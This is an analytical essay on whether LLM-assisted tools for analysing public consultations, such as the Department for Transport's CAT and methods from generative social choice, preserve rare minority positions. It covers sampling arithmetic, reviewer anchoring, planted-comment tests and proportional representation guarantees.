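Participants know what they meant, so they are well placed to notice when a summary leaves it out. Enríquez and colleagues call for letting participants flag misrepresentation. The Habermas Machine experiments provide some evidence that such feedback helps. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised in response to their criticisms to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check that participants weren't just favouring whatever came last, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked these below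 the statements that used the criticisms.

A carer asked "Does this summary reflect your views?" may say yes because it gives opponents a fair hearing, even if it omits their own reason. They are less likely to make this mistake if asked "Which sentence contains the reason you gave?" The question should refer to the original comment, because people's opinions can change during the process. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants reported in 30% of rounds that their view had moved closer to the group's, and such people might approve of a statement that leaves out what they first wrote.

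The council would also need to ask nearly everyone, since a random sample of 100 participants would probably include no carers. If the council sent the draft to all 5,000 and a random fifth replied, about five carers would answer, and the chance of hearing from none would be under 1%. Real replies are not random, though, and people with little time, such as carers on a morning round, may be the least likely to respond. The council could remind people whose comments the software had failed to link to any sentence in the draft.

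Simulated participants would be cheaper than real ones, but they would not show whether a summary represents small positions. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs detailed profiles of Korean citizens and compared their answers with national surveys. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of policy options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people. The simulation removed most of the variety within each group, which is where rare positions are found. A simulated carer might well approve a summary that omits the work real carers do.

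Someone still has to read the replies. If 1,000 people answer and a tenth say that their reason is missing, the official has about 100 complaints to read. Having a model summarise them and list only the most frequent would be a mistake, because the carers would account for five of the 100 and could be left out again.

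## Separate lists of rare themes and human review

One way to protect rare positions is to list them separately, so that they don't compete with common themes for space. CAT does this with its "golden insights". Officials then read a random sample of comments to check both this list and the list of main themes. The 25 home carers' problem could therefore be picked up in two ways. The model may put "carers cannot reach clients" on the rare list, or an official may come across one of their comments and add the theme.

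### How CAT finds and reviews golden insights

The Department for Transport defines golden insights as rare themes that may come from only a few respondents but are highly relevant to policy. CAT extracts them alongside the main themes during theme generation. The model also receives background on the consultation and the question, and would struggle to judge relevance without it.

Asking a model separately for unusual but important points makes it appropriate to include a point from a single comment, which could reasonably be left out of a list of main themes. However, the department's evaluation gives neither a maximum frequency nor a relevance test for golden insights, and some officials asked for clearer guidance on how these insights differ from main themes.

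The model first selects which points are relevant, and officials then refine or drop items on its list. They don't see the points it left out unless those appear in their sample. The reviewers are policy professionals and analysts, who often have information the model lacks. For example, a council officer might know that home carers already have permits under another scheme.

But the people who review the list may have helped write the proposal, and they could dismiss an objection as irrelevant because they have already rejected it. In the pilots, reviewers removed some themes for being "too specific". That is a fair reason to remove a main theme but a poor reason to remove a rare one. The carers' point, for example, is useful because it is specific. A second official from outside the policy team could check the removed items. This would take little time, because reviewers removed or substantially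 reworded only about two golden insights per question in the driving-test consultation.

CAT then maps the approved golden insights to comments, so officials can read the comments behind each one. But in the Kharkiv survey, the first live pilot, CAT generated the 24 golden insights after officials had finished reviewing the themes, so those insights did not go through the same check.

### What a random sample can reveal

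If a share p of all comments makes a particular point, the chance that a random sample of n comments misses it completely is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The department built a calculator that estimates n, the number of responses officials should read to be about 95% confident that their sample contains at least 95% of the themes. To build it, the department simulated 200,000 consultations that differed in the number of responses, the number of themes and how common each theme was. It drew a random sample from each one and recorded whether the sample contained at least 95% of the themes, then fitted a statistical model to the results.

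In the department's example, a consultation has 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each of which appears in at least 5% of responses. The calculator's suggested sample is 120 responses. By the formula, a theme in exactly 5% of responses has a 0.2% chance of being absent from that sample, so the chance that any of the 15 is absent is about 3%.

The same sample is much too small for the carers. With p at 0.5%, the chance that 120 comments include none of theirs is 55%. The table shows how quickly the necessary reading grows, using the 160 minutes per 100 responses that officials reported on average:

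| Share of comments | Chance that 120 comments contain none | Comments needed for 95% confidence | Review time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 59 | 1.6 hours |
| 2% | 9% | 149 | 4 hours |
| 1% | 30% | 299 | 8 hours |
| 0.5% | 55% | 598 | 16 hours |

(For the 25 carers among 5,000 people, the exact number is about 565, because officials would not draw the same comment twice.)

Review times varied from about one to five hours per 100 responses, so a sample of 600 could take 6 to 30 hours. If the council asked six open questions, reviewing the responses would take nearly 100 hours on average. Officials might read faster if they looked only for new points instead of assessing every theme. The median review in the disability-benefits trial of Consult took 19 seconds. At that speed, 600 comments would take just over three hours, but a reader could easily miss a point made in half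 a sentence.

In the formula, the necessary sample size depends far more on the minimum frequency of the themes than on their number. If each theme appears in 5% of comments, doubling the number of themes from 15 to 30 raises the necessary sample only from about 111 to 125. With 15 themes, lowering the frequency to 0.5% raises it from 111 to about 1,140. To use the calculator for rare themes, officials would therefore have to change its 5% assumption.

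Officials treat the suggested number as a starting point and keep reading if they are still finding themes that CAT missed. This rule works well for common themes. But an official would read an average of about 200 comments between one carer's comment and the next, so a long run of comments with no new themes is weak evidence that no rare positions remain.

The Department for Work and Pensions had to start generating themes for the disability-benefits consultation before it closed, so the Incubator for AI later had reviewers check Consult's labels on 200 responses to each question. Agreement remained high, with an F1 of 0.849, and the incubator concluded that late responses had made little difference. This is reassuring for common themes, but 200 responses are again too few to show much about positions as rare as the carers'.

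### What the live pilots measured

The Department for Transport piloted CAT on 32 live questions with 198,000 responses. Officials ended up with 749 golden insights, and the department reports a recall of 0.90. This appears to be an average over questions, and it conceals large differences between the consultations:

| Consultation | Questions | Responses per question | Golden insights per question | Precision | Recall |
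|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving-test bookings | 6 | 25,600 | 64 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| National transport strategy | 19 | 2,300 | 15 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Net-zero ports | 6 | 34 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kharkiv survey | 1 | 377 | 24 | Not reported | Not reported |

The reviewers started from CAT's own list, and the department counted a theme as missed only if a reviewer added it, so these figures cannot show that CAT found 90% of the rare positions in the comments. When reviewers removed or substantially reworded a theme, that lowered precision, not recall. Perfect recall on the driving-test questions means that reviewers added no golden insights to the six lists.

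To add a missing theme, a reviewer would normally have to come across it in the sample, notice that it wasn't on a list of about 80 main and rare themes, and consider it important. The department doesn't publish the sample sizes but reports that the review took one to five hours per question. At the average speed, that is enough time to review roughly 40 to 190 of the 25,600 responses.

Suppose CAT had missed ten more positions on one of these questions, each held by 0.2% of respondents, or about 50 people. A sample of 120 would contain about two of the ten. If reviewers added both, the measured recall would be 64 out of 66, or 97%, although the true recall would be 64 out of 74, or 86%. If they overlooked both, the measured recall would be 100%.

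The transport-strategy results are better evidence that human review works. A recall of 0.84 implies that reviewers added two or three golden insights per question. Some may have come from splitting an overly broad theme, as an official would need to do to separate the home carers from "disabled access". But these reviewers had probably read less than a tenth of the responses, so they are unlikely to have found everything missing.

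The department attributes the higher scores in the other two consultations to newer models and improvements in its method. That may be right, but recall depends on reviewers' additions, so the scores would also rise if reviewers worked less carefully or read a smaller share of the responses.

The ports consultation avoids the sampling problem because the department required officials to read every response when there were fewer than 50. The officials made no substantial changes to about 60 golden insights. This is the strongest result for rare themes in the pilots, but the case was easy because CAT had only 34 responses to process for each question. The reviewers also still worked from CAT's list.

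The department also claims that human review brings the probability of finding all main themes close to 100%, and Computer Weekly repeated this claim. The claim and the calculator behind it concern main themes, so neither is evidence about golden insights.

### Do reviewers defer to the tool?

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. The department points out that its pilot reviewers knew the policy area and the data, but two experiments suggest that the effect is large even when people can reject a model's suggestions.

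For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about vaccines and COVID-19 in New York, choosing from 20 labels. Some worked unaided and others saw suggestions from GPT-4. The researchers counted a label as correct if at least three of the five chose it.

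Groups that did not see GPT-4's suggested labels for an excerpt chose about 40% of them. Groups that saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%, whether or not the researchers disclosed that the suggestions came from an AI. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided groups' labels and 0.79 against the aided groups' labels.

Seeing a model's suggestions can change how often people apply a rare label. Unaided groups assigned "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, making it the least common reason for getting vaccinated. Groups that saw the suggestions assigned it to 19, tying it for second most common. The higher count could be right, because the suggestions may have helped people notice something they would have overlooked. But when people have seen the model's answer, their agreement with it is not independent evidence that it is right.

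*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with four policy experts, who may be harder to influence than crowdworkers because they know the subject. The experts analysed interviews about AI policy in India. Two wrote topic lists on their own and produced 27 topics between them. The other two received GPT-4's list of 22 topics and ended up with 12, mostly by grouping or removing its suggestions, and they seldom added topics of their own.

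All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these were missing from GPT-4's list in any form, and all five came from the experts who had worked without it. The five topics tended to be uncommon, appearing in an average of 6.7% of the text. The experts insisted on keeping one of them, "policing and surveillance", even though it covered only 6%.

This is close to what happened in CAT's pilots, except that nobody in them worked unaided. If all four experts had started from GPT-4's list, the five topics it missed might never have come up, and the model would have appeared to find every topic instead of 15 of 20. CAT's recall was lower in the blind test than in the pilots, which is consistent with anchoring, although the datasets also differed.

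Choi and colleagues also had the experts assign topics to four other interviews. GPT-4's recall was 57.7% when measured against unaided experts and 79.5% when measured against experts who had seen its answers. Four people and eight interviews are too few to estimate the effect's size reliably, and both experiments used older models. If the suggestions were better, deferring to them would do less harm for common themes, but reviewers might also become less likely to look for themes the model missed.

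The obvious remedy is for officials to read their sample and write down every point they find before they see the tool's list, then compare the two. Participants in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) recommended a similar approach, in which people label the material by hand and use a model only when forming themes. Some also warned that models can produce so many labels and themes that reviewing them becomes demanding, which is a concern for a list with 64 golden insights.

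Working without suggestions may take longer. The policy experts processed 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without, but the crowdworkers were no faster with them. Even at the slower pace, the council could still do this for 120 comments, and it would learn something it could not learn by reviewing the finished list.

An official can estimate how often the tool loses rare positions by reading a small blind sample of comments, though this won't find every rare position. Suppose the official reads 120 comments unaided and finds 20 points that belong to none of the main themes. If CAT's rare list contains only 10 of these, it is probably missing many others that the official has not seen. The council would then know to read more comments. The department did not make this comparison in its pilots.

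### Reading the comments most likely to contain rare positions

Someone who reads a random sample spends most of their time on common positions. Among 600 random comments on the street closure, about three would concern home carers and 57 would make other points about disabled access. Officials could find rare positions with much less reading if the software helped them choose which comments to read.

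Comments without a theme are a good place for human reviewers to start. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 comments have no theme, and these include 15 of the 25 carers' comments. Reading 50 of the 250 at random would give reviewers at least a 95% chance of finding a carer's comment. They would have to read nearly 600 comments drawn at random from the whole consultation to have the same chance.

This works only if the tool leaves comments unassigned when nothing fits. It would also miss the care worker with the hoist if the list included a theme about pavements, because the tool would assign her comment to that theme. A better tool would show officials the unassigned claims within each comment. Developers should also include unassigned comments when they measure accuracy. In the disability-benefits trial, the Incubator for AI left a response out of the F1 score if neither Consult nor the reviewer had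 given it a theme. This avoided inflating the score, but it means the score doesn't cover those responses.

Officials also need to know whether the software has processed every comment. Lambeth Council in London first pasted consultation responses into a chatbot and found that the analysis left some out, according to LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models*. The council then built a tool that sends responses to the model in batches. Comparing the numbers of comments received, processed and assigned would reveal such losses in any tool.

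The carers' comments may instead be grouped under "disabled access", where someone reading only the unassigned comments would miss them. The workflow in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* put most of its material into a few large themes, so officials looking for merged positions should probably start with the largest themes. They could ask a model to list every distinct reason within each theme, then read a few comments for each reason.

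Another possible source is the outliers found by an optional step in CAT, which flags responses that deviate from common patterns, including irrelevant, incoherent or offensive ones. Officials can customise it to look for concrete proposals, personal experiences, disability perspectives or technical expertise. A flag for personal experience could pick up the comment about the hoist even if home care had no theme, but it would also pick up hundreds of other personal stories. Software that searches for isolated texts might also miss 25 comments with similar wording.

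Searching for a named group is more direct. Before the consultation opens, the council could list the groups the closure might affect, then look for each group's concerns in the responses. A keyword search for "carer" would find "Think of the home carers!" but miss "I wash and dress two clients on this street every morning", so an LLM that can recognise a carer from a description would be more useful. Its results could include many comments about other kinds of care, which an official would have to discard.

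Lambeth's tool can also analyse themes separately for each group of respondents, such as each age group. LOTI reports positive feedback from consultation teams but no accuracy figures. Separate theme lists and searches by group work only if someone thinks of the group beforehand, whereas the council might notice home carers by reading the unassigned comments.

There is little evidence that these methods work. The Department for Transport reports no test of CAT's outlier flags or of its separate theme lists for different groups. A limited search found no study that measured how many rare positions officials recover by reading outliers or searching for a named group. The argument for both methods is based on the arithmetic and on what the software can do.

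### Planting known comments

To test the whole process, a council could copy the dataset, insert a few comments that make a point found nowhere else, run the tool and see what happens to them. For example, it could insert 25 comments from invented piano tuners who need to bring tools to customers on the street.

Testers should record the result after each step. The piano tuners might appear among the model's first proposals but be lost in merging, or they might get their own theme but be left out of the summary. Each failure would need a different fix, and the final report alone would not show which one had occurred. Planting the same position 5, 25 and 100 times in separate runs would also show how common a point has to be before the tool usually keeps it.

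Planting one position is not enough, because the model might keep the one about piano tuners only because the topic is unusual. If the council planted 20 different positions and 14 survived, the estimated survival rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. A test of this size could detect a serious problem but could not reliably compare two similar tools.

If an LLM writes the planted comments, the tool will probably do better on them than on real comments, as the models in *MIMDE* did. A more realistic test would use real comments from an earlier consultation, after two people had agreed on what each one meant. Some should make the rare point in passing, as the care worker did, because 25 clear, single-issue comments would mainly test the easy cases.

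Neither the Department for Transport nor the Incubator for AI reports a planted-comment test, and a limited search found none for other consultation tools. Francis and colleagues came close when they told a model to include chosen insights in synthetic responses, but those insights were much too common to count as rare. The practical obstacles look small, because the Department for Transport is already working on tests of whether malicious survey responses can influence CAT's analysis and could probably plant harmless rare comments in much the same way.

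### Tracing themes to the original text

An official who finds "home carers" on a list of rare themes needs to check that someone really wrote about them. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) built a system that requires at least one word-for-word quotation for every topic it extracts. They applied it to 4,322 submissions about the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, and obtained 15,368 topic labels with 20,951 quotations.

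Software then compared each quotation with its source, allowing for small differences, and matched 99.1% of them. The model may have invented some of the nearly 190 quotations that did not match. Officials should check the quotations for rare topics first, because a rare topic might depend on a single quotation, while one false quotation among hundreds would hardly matter for a common topic.

A quotation can be genuine and still not support the label. "The pavement is a disgrace too" is a real sentence, but it would be poor evidence for a theme about home carers. Bertaglia and colleagues' match rate measures only whether the quoted words are in the source, and they have not yet systematically evaluated the quality of their topics.

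Their treatment of new topics also helps capture rare positions. The model could choose from seven topics defined in advance or create a new label if none fitted. New labels made up 11.4% of the total and included concerns about age verification and censorship by payment processors, which the fixed list would have missed. There were 1,458 different new labels, many near-duplicates. The researchers first moved labels that resembled one of the seven original topics into that topic, then used clustering to combine similar labels. They reviewed the remaining low-frequency labels by hand and finished with 224 topics.

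The first of these steps could still merge the home carers' label into "disabled access" if that were among the topics defined in advance, because the software compares labels by similarity. The public dashboard shows the labels before and after merging, so an analyst could find the original label and undo the merge. This works only if the model created a separate label for home carers, and it was instructed to prefer existing topics whenever they fitted.

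Quotations cannot show a point that the model never extracted. Before extraction, software scores each paragraph from an attached document and normally skips those with low scores. It gives higher scores to longer paragraphs with few digits, and the researchers found that it handles tables, lists of recommendations and short formulaic statements badly. A carers' organisation could easily put its main request in a short bullet point. The software logs every skipped paragraph, so an official can look for the request in the log.

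The model also returned no topic for 33.6% of the passages it did receive. Some of these omissions are harmless, since its instructions were to ignore names, signatures and procedural text. If the same share of the 5,000 street-closure comments had no topic, that would be about 1,700 comments, too many for most councils to read in full. It would be sensible to search those comments for descriptions of care work. The dashboard's search function would not be enough, because it searches only the quotations that the model has already extracted.

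## Choosing statements with a guarantee of proportional coverage

A consultation report can be a short list of statements instead of a description of clusters or themes. The statements are chosen so that every sufficiently large group of people who agree on something supports at least one of them. This approach comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. It treats the statements as candidates for seats on a committee, and a participant's agreement with a statement as a vote for it.

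Listing only the most popular statements can exclude very large groups. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% agree with another, so only statements from the first set appear on the list. Polis also reports the statements that distinguish each opinion group, which makes this exclusion less likely but, as the paper points out, doesn't guarantee that it won't happen.

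### What justified representation guarantees

If n people take part and the list has k statements, an equal share is n/k people per statement. A list satisfies justified representation if, whenever at least n/k people all support the same statement, at least one of them supports something on the list.

With 5,000 participants and ten statements, n/k is 500. The condition requires only one person in a group of 500 to support a listed statement, but it applies to every possible group of that size. Suppose 1,000 people support permits for home carers. If 500 of them supported nothing on the list, those 500 would themselves be a group entitled to representation, and the list would fail the test. A list that passes can therefore leave at most 499 of the 1,000 without a statement they support.

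A simple procedure always produces such a list. It chooses the statement with the most supporters, sets those supporters aside, and repeats this with the remaining people until the list has ten statements. Suppose 500 of the people left over at the end still agreed on a statement. Every statement on the list must then have had at least 500 new supporters, or the procedure would have chosen the other statement instead. The ten statements would therefore cover all 5,000 people and leave nobody over, so no such group can exist.

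### Why the 25 carers have no claim

The 25 home carers are far below the threshold of 500. They would reach it only if the list had 200 statements:

| Statements on the list | People needed for a claim | Length at 25 words per statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 125 words |
| 10 | 500 | 250 words |
| 20 | 250 | 500 words |
| 50 | 100 | 1,250 words |
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 words |

With ten statements, the threshold is 10% of participants, so a rare position cannot reach it unless other people also support it. Proportional selection protects sizeable minorities, but including the carers' position still requires another method, such as a separate list of rare themes.

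The carers' position could gain a claim if 475 residents who didn't write about home care agreed that carers should get permits, bringing its supporters to 500. Even then, the statement about permits might not appear, because the condition is satisfied if one of the 500 also supports something else on the list, such as "Keep the street open to cars". That statement may express the supporters' stance without their reason.

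The council could also apply the method within a theme. Among the 500 people who wrote about disabled access, a list of 20 statements would lower the threshold to 25 people. Ten themes of that size would need 200 statements, so this saves space only if the council does it for a few themes.

### Letting a model draft the statements

In most consultations people write comments and nobody votes, so the software has no record of who supports what. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use an LLM to fill this gap. It drafts new statements and predicts how each participant would rate them. For the street closure, the procedure would work like this:

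1. The model drafts several statements that might suit 500 or more of the 5,000 participants.
2. It predicts every participant's rating of every draft.
3. The software finds the 500th-highest rating for each draft and chooses the draft for which this rating is highest.
4. It assigns that statement to the 500 people with the highest predicted ratings and sets them aside.
5. It repeats the process with the remaining 4,500 people, until it has ten statements.

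The researchers designed this procedure to satisfy a stronger condition, balanced justified representation. Each statement must represent an equal share of the participants, and no group of n/k people may all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below it.

The balanced condition's equal shares prevent an unfairness that the original condition, justified representation, allows. Suppose two-thirds of participants support statements A and B, and the other third supports C and D. A list of A, C and D satisfies the original condition, although it gives two of the three places to a third of the people.

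Ratings also help distinguish positions from stances. A carer might say that "Keep the street open to cars" captures her view "moderately", and that a statement about visiting clients with equipment captures it "exceptionally". A yes-or-no vote could record support for both. But with ten statements, the condition still wouldn't require anything better for her unless 500 people shared her preference.

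### What the proofs assume

Fish and colleagues prove that their procedure always satisfies the balanced condition if the model predicts every rating exactly and finds the best statement among all possible statements, including ones nobody has written. The proof shows that the selection rule is sound, but no real model can meet these requirements, so experiments are needed to assess the model's quality.

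Another theorem shows that if the model can read no more than an eighth of the participants before drafting a statement, no procedure can guarantee even ordinary justified representation in every case without an enormous number of drafts. For 5,000 people and ten statements, the theorem's formula gives about 250 quadrillion drafts.

This result relies on contrived examples in which every small set of people has a statement that only they like. Real opinions probably have more structure. The researchers prove that, if they do, the model can work from random samples whose size doesn't depend on the number of participants. However, the necessary sample grows with k⁴, where k is the number of statements chosen. For ten statements that factor is 10,000, twice the number of people in the street-closure consultation, and for 200 statements it is 1.6 billion. The theorem is therefore useful for a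 very large consultation with a short list, but not for the long lists needed to include rare positions.

### A trial on abortion policy

The current version of the paper reports a trial from August 2024 in which 100 US residents answered open questions about abortion and rated five example statements on a seven-point scale, from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). The researchers hid one rating at a time and had GPT-4o predict it from the person's other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. For pairs of true ratings that differed, GPT-4o's predictions were in the right order 86.7% of the time.

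The model was worse at finding groups of people who might agree on a statement, so the researchers used clustering algorithms for this and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group. The process therefore still includes clustering, but a poor cluster does less damage here because its draft is only one of several candidates.

The procedure produced five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated them, along with five that GPT-4o had written in response to a single prompt containing all the original answers. For each list, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating:

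| How well the assigned statement captured the person's view | List from the selection procedure | List from a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| "Well" or "very well" | 15 | 19 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The elaborate procedure left 84 people feeling "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, compared with 78 for the single prompt. A difference of six people on one topic is weak evidence that the elaborate procedure is better. That topic was abortion, a familiar subject on which a model can guess the main positions more easily than it could on home carers' access to one street.

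The researchers also looked for groups whose members would all have given a higher rating to a statement from the other list than to their assigned one. The largest such group had five people for the selected list and nine for the single-prompt list, fewer than the 20 needed to violate the balanced condition. The five people gave the top rating to a statement that called for criminalising abortion in all cases, and lower ratings to their assigned statements. They made up 5% of participants, too few to be entitled to a statement of their own, so the procedure had worked as intended.

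### Selection from votes on Polis and Remesh

On Polis, the software can use real votes, but most possible votes are missing. In the Taiwanese conversation about Uber, participants voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 statements. Halpern and colleagues propose choosing which statements to show each new participant based on earlier votes, so that promising candidates for the list get more votes.

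The method gives each list of statements a score. Each participant adds 1 to the score for the first statement on the list that they support, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The software keeps replacing statements on the list as long as this raises the score. If 70 people support one set of statements and 30 others support a different set, the highest-scoring list of ten contains seven statements from the first set and three from the second.

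The researchers prove that one version of this method works if enough people vote. But their formula gives more than three trillion voters for choosing ten of 1,000 statements, with 20 votes per person and a 5% risk of failure. This is a worst-case figure, so the experiments are more informative about real conversations. Across 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 voters, an improved version passed a test for a stronger form of justified representation in 83% of runs. Choosing the most popular statements passed the same test in 62% of cases, even with every vote available.

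For these experiments, Halpern and colleagues had to estimate the missing votes in the old data. They also removed statements that more than 60% of people supported, since these made the test too easy. In a live conversation the method would use only real votes, but the guarantee would not cover statements that arrived too late for enough people to vote on them. They suggest a deadline for new statements, which would be fair to people who submitted in time but would exclude a carer who heard about the consultation in its last week.

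Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, apply the condition to comment sections, where platforms rank comments by popularity, civility or support across political groups. They tested it on ten questions about campus protests from two Remesh sessions with about 300 participants each. For each question, they chose eight comments with and without the condition:

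| Comments ranked by | People who supported none of the eight, without the condition | With the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Number of supporters | 18% | 5% |
| Support across political groups | 15% | 4% |
| A classifier that rates qualities such as reasoning and respect | 4% | 2% |

The condition gave more people a comment they supported, without using information about their politics. But these results depend on votes that Remesh inferred. A person counted as a supporter if their predicted chance of agreeing was above 50%. Like recording each person's most likely vote in Polis, this rule can erase a small group's support, and the selection procedure cannot restore it.

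### Redundant statements and word limits

In the Remesh data, satisfying justified representation took at most two comments, so the ranking score determined the other six. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) also notes that two very popular opinions can satisfy the condition for a list of seven. Because even a balanced list can contain redundant opinions, it proposes combining the balanced condition with a diversity measure calculated only from votes.

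Under ordinary justified representation, an organiser could instead use the spare places for positions too small to have a claim, such as the carers'. The balanced condition leaves much less room for this, because every statement has to represent an equal share of participants. A council that wants the list to show how common each view is should prefer the balanced condition, but the ordinary one may be better if the council mainly wants to avoid overlooking an argument.

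*Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) with the same main title, replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. Each group controls a share of the words proportional to its size. In a 1,000-word report on the street closure, the 25 carers would control five words, enough for "Permits for visiting home carers". This is an improvement on a list of ten statements, where they would control nothing, but five words leave no room for their reason. A 25-word statement would need 125 supporters or a 5,000-word report.

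The researchers compared their system with simpler methods on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from the Bowling Green conversation. One simpler method clustered the participants and wrote a statement for each cluster. On the Bowling Green data, 37% of the alternative statements they tested showed that the clustering method's list violated the balanced condition, compared with 5% for their system's list. The gap was smaller on the drug reviews.

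These tests provide little evidence about rare positions. The researchers picked the 41 Bowling Green participants by hand so that their suggestions would overlap, which probably excluded isolated opinions. GPT-4o also acted as the judge, because the researchers could not ask the original participants. Its judgements correlated only weakly with the system's own predictions, which came from the same model, so the judgements, the predictions or both must often have been wrong about what people would think.

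Another extension, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), builds fairness into the word-by-word writing of a single consensus statement.

### When the model misjudges unusual people

A guarantee based on predicted ratings is only as reliable as the predictions. In the abortion trial, a position held by 5% of the participants would account for only 25 of the 500 predictions behind the average error. The participants had also each written at least 124 words and rated other statements. A model would have much less information about someone whose whole contribution was "Think of the home carers!"

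Boehmer and colleagues show how errors weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points, a group with a claim may get statements rated 2β points lower than the guarantee would otherwise allow. If the model's drafts attract only a fraction γ of the support that the best possible statement would, a group must be 1/γ times as large to have a claim. With β = 1 and γ = 0.8, the minimum group size for a list of ten rises from 500 people to 625, and the guaranteed rating could fall from "excellently" to "well".

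The researchers also prove that no other method can offer a better guarantee given the same errors in ratings. In simulations, their method did much better than the worst case. β is the largest error for any participant, so the average of 0.93 from the abortion trial can't be used in place of β. On a seven-point scale, the guarantee no longer rules anything out once β reaches 3.

Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the model's list and on statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement revealed a violation. Otherwise, they could repeat the process or choose a list from the statements people had voted on. This is a good safeguard for groups above the threshold if enough people vote on each statement. It wouldn't help the carers, because a list of ten can omit them without violating the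 condition.

The same ratings could help officials find people whom the list represents badly. The software could show officials the comments of participants with low predicted ratings for every statement, and ask those participants to rate the list themselves. If the model wrongly predicted that the carers would be satisfied with "Keep the street open to cars", officials could learn this only from the carers' own ratings.

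Lazar and Manuali argue that LLMs should stay out of formal democratic decisions, however accurate their predictions, because fair and transparent procedures matter there for their own sake. Boehmer and colleagues partly agree, saying that their work should at most inform decisions. The distinction between informing and making decisions is reasonable, but if a council reads only the ten selected statements, the model has still narrowed what the council considers.

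### Irrelevant and harmful positions

Proportional selection can also give space to positions that organisers would rather leave out. If 600 people used the street-closure consultation to demand lower council tax, there would be enough of them to have a claim to one of the ten statements.

Organisers can limit the list to relevant statements before selection. Fish and colleagues' guarantee already covers only statements on the topic. But whoever defines the topic can then remove a position. For example, an official might exclude home care by deciding that it is a matter for social services. The council could reduce this risk by setting the rule for relevance in advance and publishing the excluded statements with the number of people who supported each.

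To deal with abusive comments, Revel and colleagues choose the most civil list that still satisfies justified representation. If a group supports several comments, the software can represent it with the most respectful one. When participants fall into a few groups, each with at least one comment that all its members support, the loss of civility has a limit. With two such groups and a list of ten comments, the list keeps at least 80% of the highest possible civility score. When opinions don't follow this pattern, the loss has no limit, because the only comment that a large group agrees on may be abusive.

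In the Remesh data, enforcing the condition lowered scores by an average of about 5% for the ranking by supporters and 15% for the classifier's ranking. The 15% loss was avoidable because the classifier's top eight comments already satisfied the condition on every question. The researchers had used a faster procedure to enforce the condition, and it chose lower-scoring comments when it didn't need to. Organisers should therefore check whether the highest-scoring list already satisfies the condition before changing it.

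Removing every statement that a classifier labels uncivil would be riskier. Revel and colleagues cite research in which such classifiers disproportionately flagged comments in African American English and comments about encounters with racism. If a large group's only shared statement is abusive, the organisers could have a model draft a civil version of it and ask the group's members whether they support the new version.
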